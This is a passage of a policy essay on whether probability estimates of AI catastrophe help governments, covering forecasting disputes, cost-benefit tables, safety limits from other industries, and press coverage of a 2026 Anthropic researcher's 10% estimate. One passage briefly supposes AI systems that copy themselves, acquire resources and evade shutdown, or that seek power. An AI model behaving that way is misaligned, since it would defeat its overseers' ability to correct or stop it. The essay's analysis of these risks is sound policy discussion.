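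Hickman, who works for Metaculus and used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that without numbers people use words, which are vaguer. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what various expressions of likelihood meant, they disagreed widely. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

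They answer that numbers can be just as vague in practice, because experts put precise figures on their fears and policymakers then reduce those figures to general fears again. Their example is Lina Khan, who described a 15% chance of extinction as an optimistic view. But the example also supports Hickman, because nobody would have guessed 15% if Khan had only said she was an optimist.

Hickman also argues that recording probabilities lets people follow how opinion changes. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Foreign Policy and Al Jazeera published articles saying that it probably or certainly wouldn't, while President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February. These forecasts were a useful summary of confusing news, but they don't show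 that a forecast for 2100 would be equally useful, because the invasion was only weeks away and everybody soon learned the answer.

The records can also help hold people to account. Someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserves less trust when they call the technology overhyped. The XPT's results already provide a little evidence of this kind, but only about how fast AI improves, not about whether it will kill people.

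A different objection is that uncertainty doesn't justify ignoring a risk either. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without evidence. Critics respond with a different case, in which reliable evidence shows that aliens will arrive in 20 years but reveals nothing about what they want. There would still be no past cases and no useful theory, but hardly anyone would recommend ignoring the aliens.

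AI falls somewhere between the two stories, because companies are openly trying to build systems more capable than people but may not succeed. A government can't treat an unknown risk as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor don't advise governments to do nothing, but they assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation, and Hickman reasonably asks how large they think the increase would be.

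Karger makes a more modest case in the 80,000 Hours interview. People at congressional hearings on AI already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely state a figure. Published estimates give them a common starting point, so someone can say they are more worried than the experts and explain why. Karger accepts that both the experts and the superforecasters might be wrong.

Karger also concedes that a policymaker can't easily rely on a "black box number" from a group of people recruited online. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where Karger works, use a forecast of retail sales partly because they know how its makers calculate it. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want forecasters to publish their evidence and methods, and they praise the XPT for doing so. Both sides agree that the reasons behind a forecast matter more to a government than the median estimate,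 but they disagree about whether the median adds anything.

### What depends on the exact figure

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The expected number of lives saved is:

800 million × probability of catastrophe × 0.1

Suppose also that the government is willing to spend up to $1 million per life saved.

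| Probability of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Most the measure should cost |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 80 | $80 million |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $80 billion |
| 1% | 800,000 | $800 billion |
| 10% | 8 million | $8 trillion |

A $1 billion testing programme with this effect would be worthwhile at any risk above 1 in 80,000, so it would be justified whether the true figure is 0.1%, 1% or 10%. A $200 billion restriction would be worthwhile only if the risk exceeded 0.25%, and a $2 trillion one only if it exceeded 2.5%. That last threshold falls between the XPT superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% by 2100 and the LEAP experts' 5%. A precise estimate is therefore necessary for very expensive measures but not for cheap ones.

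The size of the risk also doesn't matter when a government chooses between two measures against the same danger. If one cuts the risk by 10% for $10 billion and the other by 5% for $1 billion, the second saves five times as many lives per dollar at any level of risk. Choosing between spending on AI and spending on pandemics is harder, because it requires estimates of both risks.

How well a measure works matters as much as the size of the risk, so no estimate of the risk can settle whether restrictions on AI would help. At a 1% risk, a measure that cut the risk by a tenth would save 800,000 lives on average, while one that cut it by a hundredth would save 80,000. A restriction could also backfire. If it has a 60% chance of cutting a 1% risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, it saves 160,000 lives on average. With those chances reversed, it causes 160,000 deaths on average,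 and a higher estimate of the risk makes that number larger.

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that the chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth might be close to zero because people would deflect it, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. To judge the programme, a government has to compare the risk with and without it. This comparison is difficult for AI, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them, and nobody can say exactly what a world without safety work would look like. A single P(doom) doesn't measure how much good a policy would do, but the commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

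The phrase "cut the risk by 0.1%" is ambiguous. In his essay, Gowers calculates that a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of extinction would save over eight million lives. Cutting a 1% risk by a thousandth would save only about 80,000. Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety without knowing how worried to be, because the stakes are high and more people should be studying the question. That decision is reasonable over a wide range of risk estimates.

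Narayanan and Kapoor worry that in expected-value reasoning, even a minuscule chance of extinction outweighs every other concern if extinction counts as the loss of everyone who might ever live. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The table avoids this problem by counting only deaths in the catastrophe itself, but they would object to it too, since a 1% risk still appears to justify enormous spending. That spending is justified only if the 1% is roughly right and the measure it funds works, and both are in doubt.

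### Alternatives to a single figure

A government could start with the break-even point instead of the estimate. If informed estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, the $1 billion programme is worth its cost at both ends of the range, so nobody needs to agree on a number. The $200 billion restriction is worth its cost only at the high end, so officials would know that the disagreement matters. Choosing the range still takes judgement. If it has to include one in a million, even the $1 billion programme isn't worth its cost at the low end.

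Conditional forecasts can help people agree on what to do later. In the 2023 project that brought sceptics and concerned forecasters together, the median sceptic put existential catastrophe at about 0.1%, rising to 1% if testers found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. If the catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, a $2 trillion measure that cut the risk by a tenth would be worthwhile when the risk was above 0.25%. The sceptics should therefore reject the measure today but accept it after such a discovery, while the concerned group would accept it either way. Both could support a law that imposes the measure only if testers make the discovery. The sceptics gave that a 1% chance, so by their estimate the law's expected cost is only $20 billion. However, conditional forecasts can be unstable, and LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress don't show what deliberately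 slowing AI down would achieve.

Forecasts of nearer events are easier to check. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects if the questions measure something important. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that AI would match humans by 2040, but only because the question defined matching humans as performance on graduate exams. Harford sees a similar advantage in forecasting smaller AI disasters, because people can observe them and may learn something about larger ones.

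Even an accurate forecast may leave out what a planner most needs to know. Harford retells a story about a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider that much of it would come from laptops and game consoles. Scenario planning, in which people work through several futures without giving them probabilities, is meant to prevent such mistakes. It can show a government that it lacks certain emergency powers or spare hospital beds, but not how much to pay for them.

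Governments could also choose policies that help whatever the risk is. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity. They develop the policy side in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the same institute, where they recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could, for instance, pay experts to find security holes in hospitals and power grids, or screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would also help against ordinary hackers and natural diseases. Limiting access to advanced models, they argue, would help for only a few months before freely available ones caught up.

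A policy can be worthwhile at every level of risk without being the best choice at any particular one. Suppose resilience costs $10 billion and cuts the risk by 2%, while a restriction costs $200 billion and cuts it by 10%. At $1 million per life, the net benefits are:

| Probability of catastrophe | Resilience | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $6 billion | −$120 billion |
| 1% | $150 billion | $600 billion |
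| 10% | $1.6 trillion | $7.8 trillion |

With these invented numbers, resilience never loses money, but a government that chose it alone would give up $450 billion of benefit if the risk were really 1%. Resilience is also a better defence against people misusing AI than against AI systems seeking power, the danger on which the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed most. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several assumptions behind Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, including the assumption that people can stay safe by controlling advanced AI without giving it the right goals. The policies Narayanan and Kapoor prefer therefore depend partly on their own expectations about AI.

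### Safety limits from other industries

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Some industries have numerical limits on risk. Britain's safety regulator treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most an industry may impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, companies must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

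To compare AI with these limits, we can spread the risk evenly from the end of 2026 to 2100 and assume that a catastrophe would kill one person in ten.

| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Each person's yearly chance of dying in one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 740,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 74,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 7,000 |

Under the British limits, a risk of catastrophe by 2100 is intolerable above about 7% and broadly acceptable below about 0.07%. Estimates of 0.1% and 1% both fall between those limits, while 10% is above the upper one. So on this test, people whose estimates differ tenfold might still support the same rule.

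But the regulator is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. It regards a chance above 1 in 5,000 per year as intolerable for an accident that kills 50 or more. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 800 million would have to be rarer than 1 in 80 billion per year. Nearly every published estimate for AI is above that limit. When applied to AI, the regulator's two limits differ by a factor of about 80 million, so adopting one of them doesn't avoid the argument about values.

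Safety limits also shift the burden of proof to whoever makes the product. An aircraft maker must show that a new design is safe before passengers board it, so missing evidence counts against the maker. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden on people who want restrictions. When nobody can measure a risk, who bears the burden may affect the outcome more than any forecast does.

### Ten percent within a decade

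Few people outside the field had paid attention to these figures before September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post got more than 110 million views. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger agreed, gave a personal estimate above 10% "within the next decade", and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

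*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded within days with an essay calling for international cooperation to pace AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, also responded quickly by arranging a briefing for other senators.

Hubinger had specified the event and the period, but not a method, and the details soon changed as others repeated the figure. Coxon's deadline was about 2030 and Hubinger's about 2036. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and date in its headline, although the article quoted both correctly. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped "more than" and described the figure as the risk without proper safeguards, a condition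 absent from Hubinger's sentence. With that condition, the figure would imply a lower overall risk, because developers might adopt the safeguards.

Journalists also compared figures for different events. The Axios article on the extinction debate put Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of extinction beside Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes much milder than extinction. Shendruk listed five people's figures, from above 0% to above 95%, in a table with no dates. Some researchers' wording was loose too. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be as bad as human extinction.

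The number came with no method to examine, so people judged it by who had given it and why. Some saw it as fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The computer scientist Cal Newport treated it as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that a percentage from the head of alignment science sounds like an expert's measurement, though no one has data on AI extinctions. Gold would prefer that researchers explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number.

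*Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) explains why people can mistake an expert's guess for something more reliable. Most percentages they hear from experts, such as the chance of rain or of surviving an operation, come from an established procedure. If a financial adviser put your chance of losing everything at 0.05% and later admitted to guessing, you would feel misled, even if the guess was sincere.

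Valentine suggests several ways to phrase such a warning, each with a drawback. A researcher can give a number after explaining that there are no good models, but people who quote the number will usually leave out the explanation. Calling the risk "small but serious" avoids false precision but hides whether the speaker means 1% or 20%. Saying only that the risk is far too high conveys even less. Citing a survey's median is at least accurate if the speaker describes the survey question correctly. The January 2024 headlines about a 5% chance of extinction described it incorrectly.
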